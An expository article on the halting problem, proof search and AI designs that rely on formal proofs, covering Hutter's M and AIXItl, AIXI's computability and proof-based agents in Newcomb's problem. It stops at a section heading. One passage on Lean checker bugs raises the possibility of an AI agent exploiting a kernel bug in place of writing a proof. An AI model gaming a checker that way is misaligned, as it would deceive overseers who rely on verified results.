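# Proof search and halting guarantees in AI designs

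## What does it take to know that a program will stop?

A program halts, or terminates, if it finishes after a finite number of steps; otherwise it runs forever. In several proposed designs for AI systems, the system may run a program, rely on its output or install it in place of its own code only after finding a formal proof of some statement about it. In some designs the statement is that the program halts, while in others it concerns the program's output and a clock ensures that the program stops. Both kinds of design rest on the same body of theory, most of it from the 1930s to the 1950s, about what an algorithm can determine about other programs and how much computation that takes.

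Suppose an AI system receives a program and an input, and could use the program's output. If the system runs the program and waits for it to finish, it may wait forever. If it gives up at some point, the program might have finished a second later. Can the system find out beforehand whether the program will stop?

Sometimes this is easy:

```
n = 1000000
while n > 0:
    n = n - 1
print("done")
```

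The counter drops by one on each pass and the loop ends when it reaches zero, so the program stops after a million passes. Nobody has to run it to see that. The next program is just as short:

```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
print(n)
```

Each test takes a finite time, because only finitely many primes lie below n. The loop ends only if it reaches an even number that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that no such number exists, so the program halts if and only if the conjecture is false. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18 and found no exception, so the program gets at least that far without stopping. *A Lock-Free, Fully GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026) still treats this as the record. Nobody knows whether the program stops after that. The conjecture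 was still open on 3 December 2026, when 新智元 published *中国网友集结AI军团，正式挑战哥德巴赫猜想！进度条已过半* (2026), an article about volunteers who are pooling their AI agents to work on it.

The difficulty does not come from complexity hidden in the phrase "is the sum of two primes". A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. Its number of states is a fair measure of its complexity. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) presented a Goldbach machine with 4,888 states. According to Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, 25 states are enough.

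### Why no algorithm can answer for every program

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input. No algorithm can do it, and the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose someone has written a function `halts(p, x)` that always finishes and always answers correctly. Programs are text, so one program can take the text of another as its input, or even its own text. Now write this:

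```
def q(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop for ever
    else:
        stop
```

When `q` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts(q, q)` returns yes and stops at once if it returns no, so the answer is wrong either way. Therefore `halts` cannot exist. The argument does not depend on how `halts` works, so a cleverer algorithm does not help. It does not rule out a tester that is right about a huge class of programs and answers "don't know" for the rest.

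Textbooks usually credit this proof to Alan Turing's paper of 1936. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not occur in that paper, and that Turing designed his machines to run for ever, printing the digits of a number. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar self-referential argument in 1952, and the phrase "halting problem" first appears in Martin Davis's book of 1958. (Hamkins and Nenu still think a qualified credit to Turing is reasonable, since he supplied nearly all the machinery.)

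Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. It concerns properties of a program's behaviour, meaning what it outputs on which inputs and where it fails to halt, rather than properties of its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, suppose a tester could always tell whether a program ever outputs a negative number. To find out whether `p` halts on `x`, we could write a new program that runs `p` on `x`, discards the result, and then outputs −1. The new program outputs a negative number exactly if `p` halts on `x`, so the tester would solve the halting problem.

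Rice's theorem does not cover questions with a fixed limit on running time. For example, a program can decide whether `p` halts on `x` within a thousand steps by running `p` on `x` for that many steps and checking whether it has halted.

### What running a program can show

If a program halts, running it with no time limit will eventually show this. If it never halts, running it will never prove that, because a program that has run for a year might still halt at the next step.

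Watching a program run for a long time also reveals little about whether it will stop. Blanchard and colleagues studied all the Turing machines with five states and two symbols, each starting on a blank tape. One of them, called "Skelet #1", behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before settling into an endless loop, and no physical computer could run it that far one step at a time.

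Running a program would show whether it halts or runs forever if we knew how long to wait. Blanchard and colleagues proved that any five-state machine that halts does so within 47,176,870 steps, so one still running after that will never halt. To prove this, they had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and 13 of those machines needed individual proofs. No algorithm can compute this limit for every size of machine, because it would let us decide halting by running each machine up to its limit.

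### Checking a proof and finding one

Running a program cannot show that it runs for ever, so showing this takes a proof. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. One example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. ZF set theory is much stronger, enough for nearly all of ordinary mathematics. A system is sound if it proves only true statements. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, uses the textbook definition of a proof as a sequence of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of the rules. Systems like these can also express statements about programs, such as "`p` takes n steps on input `x`".

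Checking a proof in this sense requires no insight. A proof checker is a program that checks whether each formula in the list is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. The list is finite, so the checker always halts. Hutter estimates that checking a proof of l bits takes about l² steps, up to a constant factor.

A blind proof search writes out every possible text in order of length and runs the checker on each until one proves the wanted statement. It finds a proof if one exists, and otherwise runs forever unless someone stops it. There are nearly 2^(l+1) texts of up to l bits, so each extra bit doubles the work. A proof of 1,000 bits is about two lines of typing. Checking it takes about a million steps, but a blind search for it may have to go through about 2 × 10^301 candidates.

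A case from November 2026 shows how much longer it can take to find a proof than to check one. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language whose software checks formal proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude found it after about six weeks of guided search, following more than a century and a half of failed attempts by others. Checking it took about a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the exported proof fills 61.6 gigabytes, and that one independent checker accepted it in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 processor threads and another in 3 minutes 15 seconds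 on 64. The checkers accepted the proof even though no human yet fully understands the argument, as the mathematician James Maynard noted in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Lean also lets a proof include a computation that the checker must run, so the length of a proof does not determine how much work checking takes as closely as it does in Hutter's simpler system. A third checker hit its default step limit on five of the 175,187 files, and all five passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

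Even when a checker accepts a proof, the checker may have a bug, or the proof may be valid but prove the wrong statement. Lean relies on a small trusted component, the kernel, to check proofs. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes a spike in the bugs people found in Lean's kernel and in other checkers during 2026, after AI models became good at looking for them. Some people began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a proof, though Breitner has seen no agent try this unasked. His remedy is a checker that has itself been proved correct. To guard against proving the wrong statement, volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities used two separate tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis that experts had already vetted (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

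Blanchard and colleagues, who wrote while the hypothesis was open, mention a 744-state machine that encodes it in the same way as the 25-state machine encodes Goldbach's conjecture. If that encoding is right, which the Lean check did not cover, the result implies that the 744-state machine never halts. Running the machine for any length of time could not have shown this.

### Some programs run for ever without a proof

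It would be convenient if every program that never halts had a proof of the fact. One could then run the program and search for the proof side by side:

```
def decide(p, x):
    for n = 1, 2, 3, ...:
        if p halts on x within n steps:
            return "halts"
        if the n-th proof in the system ends in "p never halts on x":
            return "never halts"
```

One way to test whether a program halts is to run it while searching a formal system for a proof that it never will. If the system is sound, this procedure never gives a wrong answer. If the system also had a proof for every non-halting program, the procedure would always finish and so would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So for any sound formal system, there are programs that run forever but have no proof in the system that they do. This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931, applied to halting.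 Adding axioms may supply the missing proof for one program, but the larger system, if it is still sound, will lack proofs for others.

Blanchard and colleagues cite a 748-state machine that searches the proofs of ZF set theory and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs for ever, but ZF cannot prove that it does. Such a proof would establish ZF's consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Later constructions need 636 states, or 432 if the latest one survives verification. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZF cannot determine the maximum running time of 20-state machines, and that Peano arithmetic cannot do so for 10-state machines. If he is right, the problem arises for programs much smaller than the Goldbach machine.

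### A halting run is its own proof

Proofs that a program halts are quite different from the proofs of non-halting discussed above. If `p` halts on `x` after 500 steps, we can list the state of the computer at the start and after each step. Each state follows from the previous one by a mechanical rule, and in the last state the program has stopped. This list, called the execution trace, is in effect a proof that `p` halts on `x`. Any formal system that can handle elementary arithmetic can express it, and Peano arithmetic is more than enough.

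If a program `p` halts on an input `x`, there is a proof that it does. Conversely, if a sound system proves that `p` halts on `x`, then it does. An unlimited search for such a proof therefore succeeds exactly when `p` halts on `x`. An AI system can't settle any more cases by searching for a proof before running `p` once, because the search goes on forever whenever the run would.

The second half of that equivalence requires soundness, not just consistency. If ZF is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it remains consistent when we add the axiom "ZF is inconsistent". But the enlarged system proves that the 748-state machine halts, which is false. An AI that trusted this proof would wait forever for the machine to stop.

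Searching for a proof that a program halts can take far more computation than running the program. A trace is at least as long as the run it records, and a blind search reaches a text of l bits only after trying exponentially many shorter ones. If the trace is the only proof, it is absurd to search for it instead of running the program.

### Three reasons to search anyway

A proof that a program halts can be far shorter than the run. If the countdown loop started from 10^100, it would take 10^91 seconds at a billion passes a second, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. The proof that it halts would still be the same single sentence, with the number changed. Some small Turing machines are more extreme. Blanchard and colleagues report that the six-state machine with the longest known halting run takes more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. In this notation, 2↑↑k is a tower of k twos, each the exponent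 of the one below, and 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of twos whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. People know that this machine stops because they reasoned about it, since nobody will see it finish.

An AI deciding whether to wait for a program would not gain much from learning that the program halts. It needs a time bound, a computable function that gives, for each input, a number of steps the program will not exceed. It also cannot count on a short proof of halting. If there were a computable function f such that every halting program of length n had a halting proof of at most f(n) symbols, then checking all texts up to that length would decide the halting problem, which no program can do. So for any computable function f, there are halting programs whose shortest halting proofs are longer than f(n) symbols.

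The second reason is that one proof can cover all inputs, while a run covers only one. The one-sentence argument for the countdown loop works for any starting number, so it covers infinitely many runs. Hutter writes the general statement as a single formula: for all inputs y, the running time of `p` on y is at most t(y). A system that will keep a piece of code and use it on new inputs needs a guarantee of this kind, because no number of test runs can establish a bound for all inputs.

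A third advantage of a proof over a test run is that the proof is available before the code has done anything. A run may delete files or send messages before it finishes, and if the code replaces part of the AI system itself, nothing may be left that can stop the run. Running the program in isolation first avoids some of these problems. This works when the input is known in advance and the run is short, but it helps less with code that will act later in circumstances nobody can reproduce.

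### Halting on every input is a harder question

The second reason is also where proof search gets into new difficulty. "`p` halts on `x`" is a claim that some number of steps exists after which the program has stopped, and a finite trace can confirm it. "`p` halts on every input" is a claim about infinitely many runs, and no trace confirms it. (A program with this property is a total program.)

A program adapted from an example by Hamkins and Nenu takes a number n and searches for two primes above n that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. It stops as soon as it finds such a pair, which happens quickly on every input that anybody is likely to try. But it halts on all inputs if and only if there are infinitely many twin primes, which Hamkins and Nenu describe as an open question.

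For a single input, halting guarantees a proof. For all inputs, that guarantee disappears, and another diagonal argument shows it. Fix a sound formal system and consider programs that take and return whole numbers. Searching through the proofs of the system yields a list of all the programs that provably halt on every input. Now define:

```
def d(n):
    find the n-th program on the list
    run it on n
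    return its output + 1
```

The list never runs out, so the first line always finishes. The system is sound, so every program on the list halts on every input, and the second line finishes too. Therefore `d` halts on every input. But `d` cannot be on the list, because if it were the k-th program, d(k) would equal d(k) + 1. So the system has no proof that `d` halts on every input. It can still prove that `d` halts on any particular number by tracing the run on that input.

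A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program halts on any given input. One question to it would settle Goldbach's conjecture, but finding out whether a program halts on every input would take infinitely many. In 1936 Turing asked whether a program goes on printing digits for ever, which Hamkins and Nenu note is strictly harder than the halting problem. For any digit-printing program, one can write a second program that, on input n, runs the first until n digits have appeared and then stops. The second program halts on every input exactly if the first prints for ever, so a test for halting on every input would also solve Turing's problem. An AI system that requires a proof of halting on all inputs will therefore reject some programs that do always halt, however long it searches.

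## Why do two theoretically optimal designs search for proofs?

Around 2000 Marcus Hutter, then at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, designed two systems that look for formal proofs about programs before relying on them. One is M, an algorithm that solves any precisely specified problem almost as fast as the best program that provably solves it. The other is AIXItl, an agent that chooses actions in an unknown world to collect reward. M looks for proofs of something slightly weaker than halting, AIXItl looks for proofs of something else altogether, and both use a clock.

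An older method that needs no proofs makes it easier to see what the proofs are for.

### Running every program at once

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a way to solve a problem without knowing any algorithm for it, as long as answers are easy to check. In factoring, for example, finding two numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but multiplying two candidates to check them takes almost none. Levin search runs every possible program in parallel and gives a program of l bits a fraction 2^(−l) of the computing time. It checks whatever each program prints and stops at the first correct answer.

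Suppose some 20-bit program finds the factors, and running it and checking its answer takes 1,000 steps. Levin search gives that program about one millionth of the time, so the search needs at most about a billion steps, even if nobody knows which program it is. The slowdown grows quickly with the program's length, and for a 1,000-bit program it is a factor of about 10^301.

The halting problem does not prevent Levin search from working, because the many programs that run forever each use only their own small share of the time while the others continue. Levin search therefore needs neither a proof that a program halts nor a step limit for it.

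Its weak point is checking, because it has to test the outputs of a vast number of programs. Hutter's 2002 paper gives matrix multiplication as a case where checking is too slow. He knew of no way to check the product of two n × n matrices in fewer than about n^2.81 steps, which is what Volker Strassen's fast algorithm needs to compute the product. Yes-or-no questions can be worse, since a program that prints "no" may give the search nothing to check. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, does not fit either, because an action's consequences come later and nobody can tell whether it was good just by looking at it.

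### Checking the program instead of its answers

M avoids the problem by searching for a proof that a program always gives the right answer. With such a proof, it doesn't need to test any particular answer.

M starts from a specification, written p\*, of the function that it has to compute. Often p\* is itself a program, only a slow one. Given an input x, M runs three processes side by side:

- The proof search gets 10% of the time. It goes through all proofs in a fixed formal system in order of length. It looks for proofs that some program p computes the same function as p\* and takes no more than t(y) steps on any input y. Here t is a second program, which computes the time bound. Each pair (p, t) that has such a proof goes on a list.
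- Another 10% goes to computing the bounds on the list for the actual input x. M runs all of these computations in parallel and gives shorter pairs a larger share, as in Levin search. It keeps a note of the lowest bound so far and of the program that belongs to it.
- The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest bound. M runs it for one step, then starts again and runs it for two, then four, then eight, and switches to a better program at a restart if one has turned up. When a program finishes, M prints the result and stops everything.

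At the start the list is empty, so the third process runs p\* itself.

Hutter proves that for every program p and bound t for which the system has such a proof,

```
time of M on x  ≤  5 · t(x)  +  d · time(t(x))  +  c
```

where time(t(x)) is the number of steps it takes to compute the bound. The numbers d and c depend on p, t and the proof but not on x. If the bound is easy to compute, the first term dominates for large inputs, and M takes about five times as long as the bound allows for p. This holds even if no human has ever thought of p.

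The factor of five comes from the restarts. A program that needs t(x) steps may just miss one limit and finish under the next, in which case the runs take up to 4·t(x) steps in total. The third process gets 80% of the time, so this becomes up to 5·t(x). Giving this process a larger share would bring the factor down towards four, but would raise c and d.

In the matrix multiplication example, p\* is the standard method, which needs n²(2n − 1) steps, a little under 2n³. Strassen's algorithm needs at most some constant times n^2.81, and computing that bound takes only about log²n steps. So M, given only the standard method, multiplies large matrices within about five times Strassen's bound. Hutter did not know whether any algorithm needs only about n² log n steps. If one exists and has the required proof, M already comes within a factor of about five of it for large enough n.

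### What the constants amount to

Hutter gives formulas for both constants. With l(p), l(t) and l(proof) for the lengths in bits,

```
d = 40 · 2^(l(p) + l(t))
c = 40 · 2^(l(proof) + 1) · O(l(proof)²)
```

In the formula for c, the power of two is the number of texts that the proof search may have to try, and the square is the time needed to check one of them. The 40 is ten times four. The ten is there because the search gets a tenth of the time, and the four comes from the restarts.

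For a proof of 1,000 bits, c is about 10^309 steps if the constant hidden in the O is 1. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 10^291 seconds. The constant d is smaller but still too large to be practical. If p and t have 100 bits each, it is about 6 × 10^61.

The standard method multiplies any two matrices with fewer than about 10^103 rows in less than 10^309 steps. Below that size the theorem does not guarantee any gain over the standard method, and a formal correctness proof for Strassen's algorithm would surely be much longer than 1,000 bits. On matrices that people use, M would never find a proof. With n = 1,000, the third process would finish the standard method within about 10^10 steps. By then the proof search would have tried all texts of up to about 20 bits, which is too short for any useful proof. M would give the right product but take up to five times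 as long as the program it started from.

Hutter himself calls the constants "tremendous". He notes that M incurs c only once if it keeps the state of its proof search from one input to the next, and that a good theorem prover could replace the blind enumeration. He also speculates that certain kinds of proof that are exceptionally quick to check could reduce both constants to their logarithms, but it is hard to see how, since quicker checking would not reduce the number of candidates. He ends the paper by asking whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs tends to produce programs that are slow on inputs of practical size, and he thinks his examples suggest that it does.

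### When the proof guarantees halting

A proof that p takes no more than t(y) steps on any input y guarantees that p halts on x if t returns a number for x. But t is also a program and may run forever, so the proof does not guarantee that p halts on every input.

A proven time bound doesn't guarantee that a program halts. Let t be the program that runs p, counts the steps and prints the total. It is easy to prove that p never takes more than t(x) steps, and the proof works for every p, including one that runs forever on some inputs, where t runs forever too. Hutter notes that such pairs will appear on M's list.

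They do little damage, because M never waits for a bound. It gives each bound computation a small share of the time and considers a program only once its bound for x has arrived as a number. From then on it is certain that p halts on x, provided the formal system is sound. (An unsound system might prove a low bound for a program that never halts. M could then restart that program with larger and larger limits forever, because nothing with a lower bound came along to replace it.)

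M can therefore list a program that halts on every input even without a proof that it halts, as long as there is a proof that it computes the right function. The program's own step count then serves as the bound. The guarantee is much worse in that case. Computing the bound takes about as long as running the program, so M can take up to 5 + d times as long as the program.

M also cannot add itself to the list. The computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that the formal system cannot prove that M computes the same function as p\*. Such a proof would establish the system's own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Hutter uses ordinary mathematics, outside the formal system, to argue that M works.

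### Why ignoring some programs is unavoidable

M's guarantee of being within a factor of five of the best program seems to conflict with the speed-up theorem that Manuel Blum published in 1967. The theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another one is far faster on all but finitely many inputs.

M considers only programs that have proofs. Suppose M is working on one of Blum's problems. Since M is a program that solves the problem, some other program is, say, a hundred times faster on all large inputs. If the formal system could prove that program correct and give it a tight bound that is quick to compute, M would be only about five times slower, which contradicts the factor of a hundred. So the faster program has no such proof, and M ignores it.

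The same restriction explains the word "shortest" in the paper's title. Blum's ever faster programs also get ever longer, but this does not happen among programs with proofs. If M is given the shortest program that provably computes the function as its specification, the combination is longer than that program by a fixed number of bits, and the same theorem about speed applies to it, with different constants.

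Hutter thinks that requiring proofs is often a mild restriction in practice, because people who design an algorithm for a well-specified problem usually prove that it works and often prove a time bound too. He concedes that the theorem does not help with poorly specified problems. His other design is for an agent in an unknown world, where no specification lists the right actions.

### AIXI, which no program can compute

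AIXItl is a computable substitute for an ideal agent called AIXI. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes both. The agent operates in cycles, and in each cycle it performs an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its goal is to maximize its total reward up to some horizon.

If the agent knew which program generates its world, it could in principle find the best actions by trying out all the possibilities. AIXI does not know this, so it considers every program q that would have produced the observations so far and gives it a weight of 2^(−l(q)), where l(q) is the length of q in bits. Simple worlds count for more than complicated ones. A policy is a program that chooses actions, and its value is

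```
V(p) = sum over all such q of  2^(−l(q)) · (reward p would collect in q from now on)
```

AIXI takes the action of the policy with the highest value.

The sum has infinitely many terms, and no algorithm can tell in general which programs will ever reproduce the observations. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that this problem can't be avoided. Suppose some program computed AIXI's choices. We could then write a world that uses this program to predict AIXI. The world gives no reward as long as the agent does what the program predicts, and gives full reward forever once the agent does anything else. AIXI always does what the program predicts, so it never receives any reward and learns to expect none. But the world is a program too, so it has some fixed positive weight in AIXI's sum, and a different action must be worth at least that much. AIXI would be rejecting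 the better action, which contradicts its definition.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper limit of its measure of intelligence, and treats the incomputability of both AIXI and the measure as the main difficulty.

### The version that Hutter rejected

Hutter examined a version of AIXI that considers only worlds whose programs have at most l bits and run within time t, but he thought it useless in practice. This agent is not AIXItl, although people often describe AIXItl this way.

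That agent averages over the permitted hypotheses and then searches through every possible sequence of actions and observations up to the horizon. With two possible actions, two possible observations and a horizon of 50 cycles, there are 2^100 sequences, or about 10^30. The hypotheses multiply this by a further 2^l·t. The guarantee is also weak, because the agent is sure to do well only in comparison with agents that use the same exhaustive search. Hutter remarks that a chess player who looks through all the moves in a reasonable time plays very badly, so being better than that player means little.

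In AIXItl, the limits l and t apply to the policies. A policy may choose its actions by any method, as long as it fits into l bits and needs at most t steps per cycle. The worlds in the sum have no such limits, so AIXItl judges policies by the full value V. But V is not computable, which is why AIXItl searches for proofs.

### Ratings with a proven ceiling

Since AIXItl cannot compute V for a policy, it requires each policy to supply an estimate. In every cycle the program p must output an action and a rating w, and AIXItl follows the program with the highest rating. This would obviously go wrong if programs could print any rating they liked, because the winner would be whichever program printed the largest number. AIXItl therefore admits a program only if it finds a proof of a statement that Hutter calls VA(p), for "valid approximation":

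```
VA(p): for every cycle and every history,
       if p outputs a rating w, then w ≤ V(p) for that history
```

The statement means that p's rating never exceeds the reward p can expect. It does not imply that p's actions are good. Because rewards are never negative, a program that always prints a rating of 0 satisfies the statement however foolishly it acts, but it is never chosen over a program with a higher rating.

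VA(p) does not imply that p halts. A program that loops forever and prints nothing never outputs a rating, so it satisfies VA(p) trivially, and this is normally easy to prove. AIXItl will accept such programs, but it stops any program that has not answered within t steps and sets its rating to 0. A proof of halting would add little, since the agent could not use an answer that came after t steps.

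One can prove w ≤ V(p) even though V is uncomputable, because V can be approximated from below. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so one can run the world programs side by side and add a term whenever one of them has reproduced the history and produced some reward. The running total never falls and never exceeds the true value. Hutter considers programs that do this for i steps and then print the total as their rating, along with the best action found so far. Each of these programs has a proof of VA, and as i grows, their ratings approach the highest value that any policy can have.

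Proving an upper bound, by contrast, would require showing that the world programs still running will never contribute much more, which means proving that many of them never produce the right output. AIXItl needs only facts that a finite run can confirm.

This depends on the goal being a sum of non-negative rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to agents that pursue other goals, and finds that the value of some of these goals may be impossible to approximate from below. An AIXItl for such a goal would not be guaranteed to find programs whose ratings are both high and provable.

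### Nine steps and their cost

AIXItl has three settings: the maximum length l of a program, the number of steps t per cycle, and the length l_P of the proofs it considers.

1. Write out every string of l_P bits and check whether it is a proof of VA(p) for some program p. Keep the programs for which a proof turns up.
2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. Put a clock on the others. If a program has not produced its rating and action after t steps of a cycle, stop it and give it a rating of 0 and an arbitrary action.
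4. Start the first cycle.
5. Run all the programs on the history so far. They keep their working memory from the previous cycle.
6. Select the program with the highest rating.
7. Perform its action.
8. Receive the next observation and reward.
9. Go on to the next cycle and return to step 5.

AIXItl does all its proof search in the first step, which it performs once, before it acts. Hutter proved that AIXItl's rating is always at least as high as that of any program within the three limits. But a rating is only a proven minimum, so a program with a lower rating might earn more than the one AIXItl follows if nobody can prove how good it is.

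The setup takes on the order of l_P²·2^(l_P) steps, and each cycle takes on the order of 2^l·t. For proofs of 1,000 bits, the setup takes about 10^307 steps, a little less than the constant c for M. If the programs have at most 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, and get a million steps each, one cycle takes about 10^36 steps. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second would need longer than the age of the universe to choose each action, and the setup before the first action would take as long as 10^271 cycles.

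Longer programs would require more computation per cycle and longer proofs, because a proof of VA(p) has to contain p. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2000) compares the factor 2^l with the slowdown in Levin search, which people have nevertheless applied to real problems, and hopes that a direct implementation might work in toy environments. He expects it to be very difficult to remove the factor without losing generality. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself, is a later attempt to reduce such computational overhead. According to *Goedel Machines*, it can in principle speed up even the parts of its own code that cause the overhead, if it finds a proof.

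Hutter lists other limitations besides the computation required. Some programs may satisfy VA but have no proof of it, or only proofs longer than l_P, and AIXItl never considers them. Others may act well but need far too long to justify a high rating. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain complexity, a program can find good actions without some justification for them. He admits, though, that the program may not be able to turn that justification into a rating it can prove in time.

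Another difficulty is that AIXItl may follow a different program in each cycle. A program's rating concerns the reward it would collect if it stayed in charge, but the next program may have to continue a plan it would never have made. Hutter compares this to taking over a chess game from another player halfway through, though changing players between games does no harm.

### A choice of machine that blocks every proof

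*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, describes a case in which incompleteness makes AIXItl reject every program, not just a few good ones.

AIXI's definition doesn't specify which universal machine, or programming language, runs the programs. Let q be a machine that looks for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, as the 748-state machine does for ZF. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, q never halts, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it never halts. Suppose we modify an ordinary universal machine so that in cycle k it first runs q for k steps. If q has halted, the modified machine outputs a rating of 2, whatever program it was supposed to run. Otherwise it behaves like the original.

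Since q never halts, the two machines behave alike. But suppose AIXItl uses the new machine and looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic. The thesis scales rewards so that no policy has a value above 1, so a rating of 2 is always too high. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that if q halts, VA(p) is false for every p. A proof of VA(p) for even one program would yield a proof that q never halts. No such proof exists, so AIXItl's list stays empty, however large l, t and l_P are, and it never acts.

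Nobody would deliberately choose this machine, and the argument does not work with an ordinary one. Still, the argument shows that there can be no general guarantee that AIXItl finds a usable program, even with unlimited resources. The construction also works for any other formal system that cannot prove its own consistency, so stronger axioms do not remove the problem.

In 2000 Hutter stated that AIXItl converges to AIXI as l and t grow, but in the later account he wrote only that he expected this "in some sense". With the altered machine, AIXItl cannot converge to AIXI because the list is empty at every setting.

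### Approximating AIXI without proofs

Hutter's 2000 paper also describes AIXI itself as computable in the weak sense that an algorithm can produce a series of trial actions that eventually settles on the right one, though nobody can tell when it has settled. Functions with this property are called limit computable. A simple example is whether a program halts. An algorithm can guess that the program runs forever, run it, and change the guess if it stops. The final guess is always right, but a guess of "runs forever" might still change.

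Leike and Hutter found that AIXI does not meet even this standard by default. One obstacle is that when two actions have exactly the same value, an algorithm that keeps improving its estimates may switch between them forever. The other obstacle arises for agents with an unlimited future. The original definition counts only rewards in futures that never end, but some world programs stop producing observations at some point, as if the world had ended. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while the other gives almost no reward and the world goes on without further rewards. The original definition assigns a higher value to the second action.

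Accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best removes the first obstacle, and counting the rewards from worlds that end removes the second. With both changes, the agent is limit computable. It is still not computable in general, because for at least one universal machine and one margin, choosing a near-optimal action is as hard as the halting problem.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* reports a better result for a variant called reflective AIXI.

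The 2025 paper describes reflective AIXI, an agent whose hypotheses include programs that can consult a "reflective oracle". This device answers questions about programs that have access to the same device. A limit-computable reflective oracle exists, so reflective AIXI has a randomised algorithm that one can stop at any time for a preliminary answer.

Leike calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated" given the limit-computable version. Limiting the computing time of an algorithm that keeps improving its choice makes it a computable agent, and as the limit grows, its behaviour does converge to near-optimal AIXI. This agent needs no ratings and no proofs of VA. Leike adds that M could speed the algorithm up. The agent would then be searching for proofs again, but they would be proofs that a faster program computes the same approximation, not proofs of how much reward a policy can expect.

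## Why would an agent decide by searching for proofs?

AIXItl judges policies by the reward they would collect from a world that has no access to AIXItl's code. If the world instead contains other programs that can read the agent's code and react to what it is going to do, the agent and those programs need to know what each other will do.

The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, yet both would rather cooperate together than defect together. Suppose the players are programs that receive each other's source code. A sensible plan is to find out whether the opponent will cooperate, and to cooperate only if it will. The obvious way to find out is to run the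 opponent:

```
def A(opponent):
    if opponent(A) == "cooperate":
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

Simulating the opponent works against a program that always cooperates or always defects. But if an agent that does this meets a copy of itself, the first copy runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on, so neither returns an answer. A step limit stops the regress, but each copy needs more steps than the other allows it, so both run out of time and defect.

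A proof can replace the simulation, because a proof of what a program returns doesn't have to go through every step of the run. Similarly, the proof that the countdown from 10^100 halts doesn't go through every step of the countdown.

### An agent inside its own universe

Between 2010 and 2012, Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov developed an agent on the discussion site LessWrong that makes all its decisions by searching for proofs. They wanted a precise version of updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent treats its decision as the output of its program, wherever in the world that program runs.

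In their setup the whole world is a program U that takes no input and returns a number, the agent's utility. The agent A is a subprogram of U, and it has the source code of both. It cannot run U to see what happens, because U would call A, which would run U again. As *From halting oracles to modal logic* points out, the universe can simply run the agent, but the agent has to reason abstractly about the universe. So for each possible action a, A searches a formal system S for a proof of a sentence of this form:

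```
if A() = a, then U() = u
```

It then returns the action with the highest u. (A can mention itself in these sentences because a program can be written so that it has access to its own text.)

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev's post on the design, applies it to Newcomb's problem, a standard test case in decision theory. There are two boxes, one with $1,000 in it and one that is closed. The agent may take only the closed box (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted action 1, and has left it empty otherwise. Here the predictor makes its prediction by running the agent:

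```
def U():
    prediction = A()
    closed = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = A()
    if choice == 1:
        return closed
    return closed + 1000
```

It is easy to prove that if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000, and that if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000. The proofs depend only on the text of U, because both calls to A return the same value whatever A does internally. An agent that finds these two proofs and no others takes the closed box and gets the million. No one has to tell the agent which parts of U are copies of itself. Scrambling the code of U doesn't change the result, as long as S can prove that the scrambled version is equivalent to the original.

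### Spurious proofs

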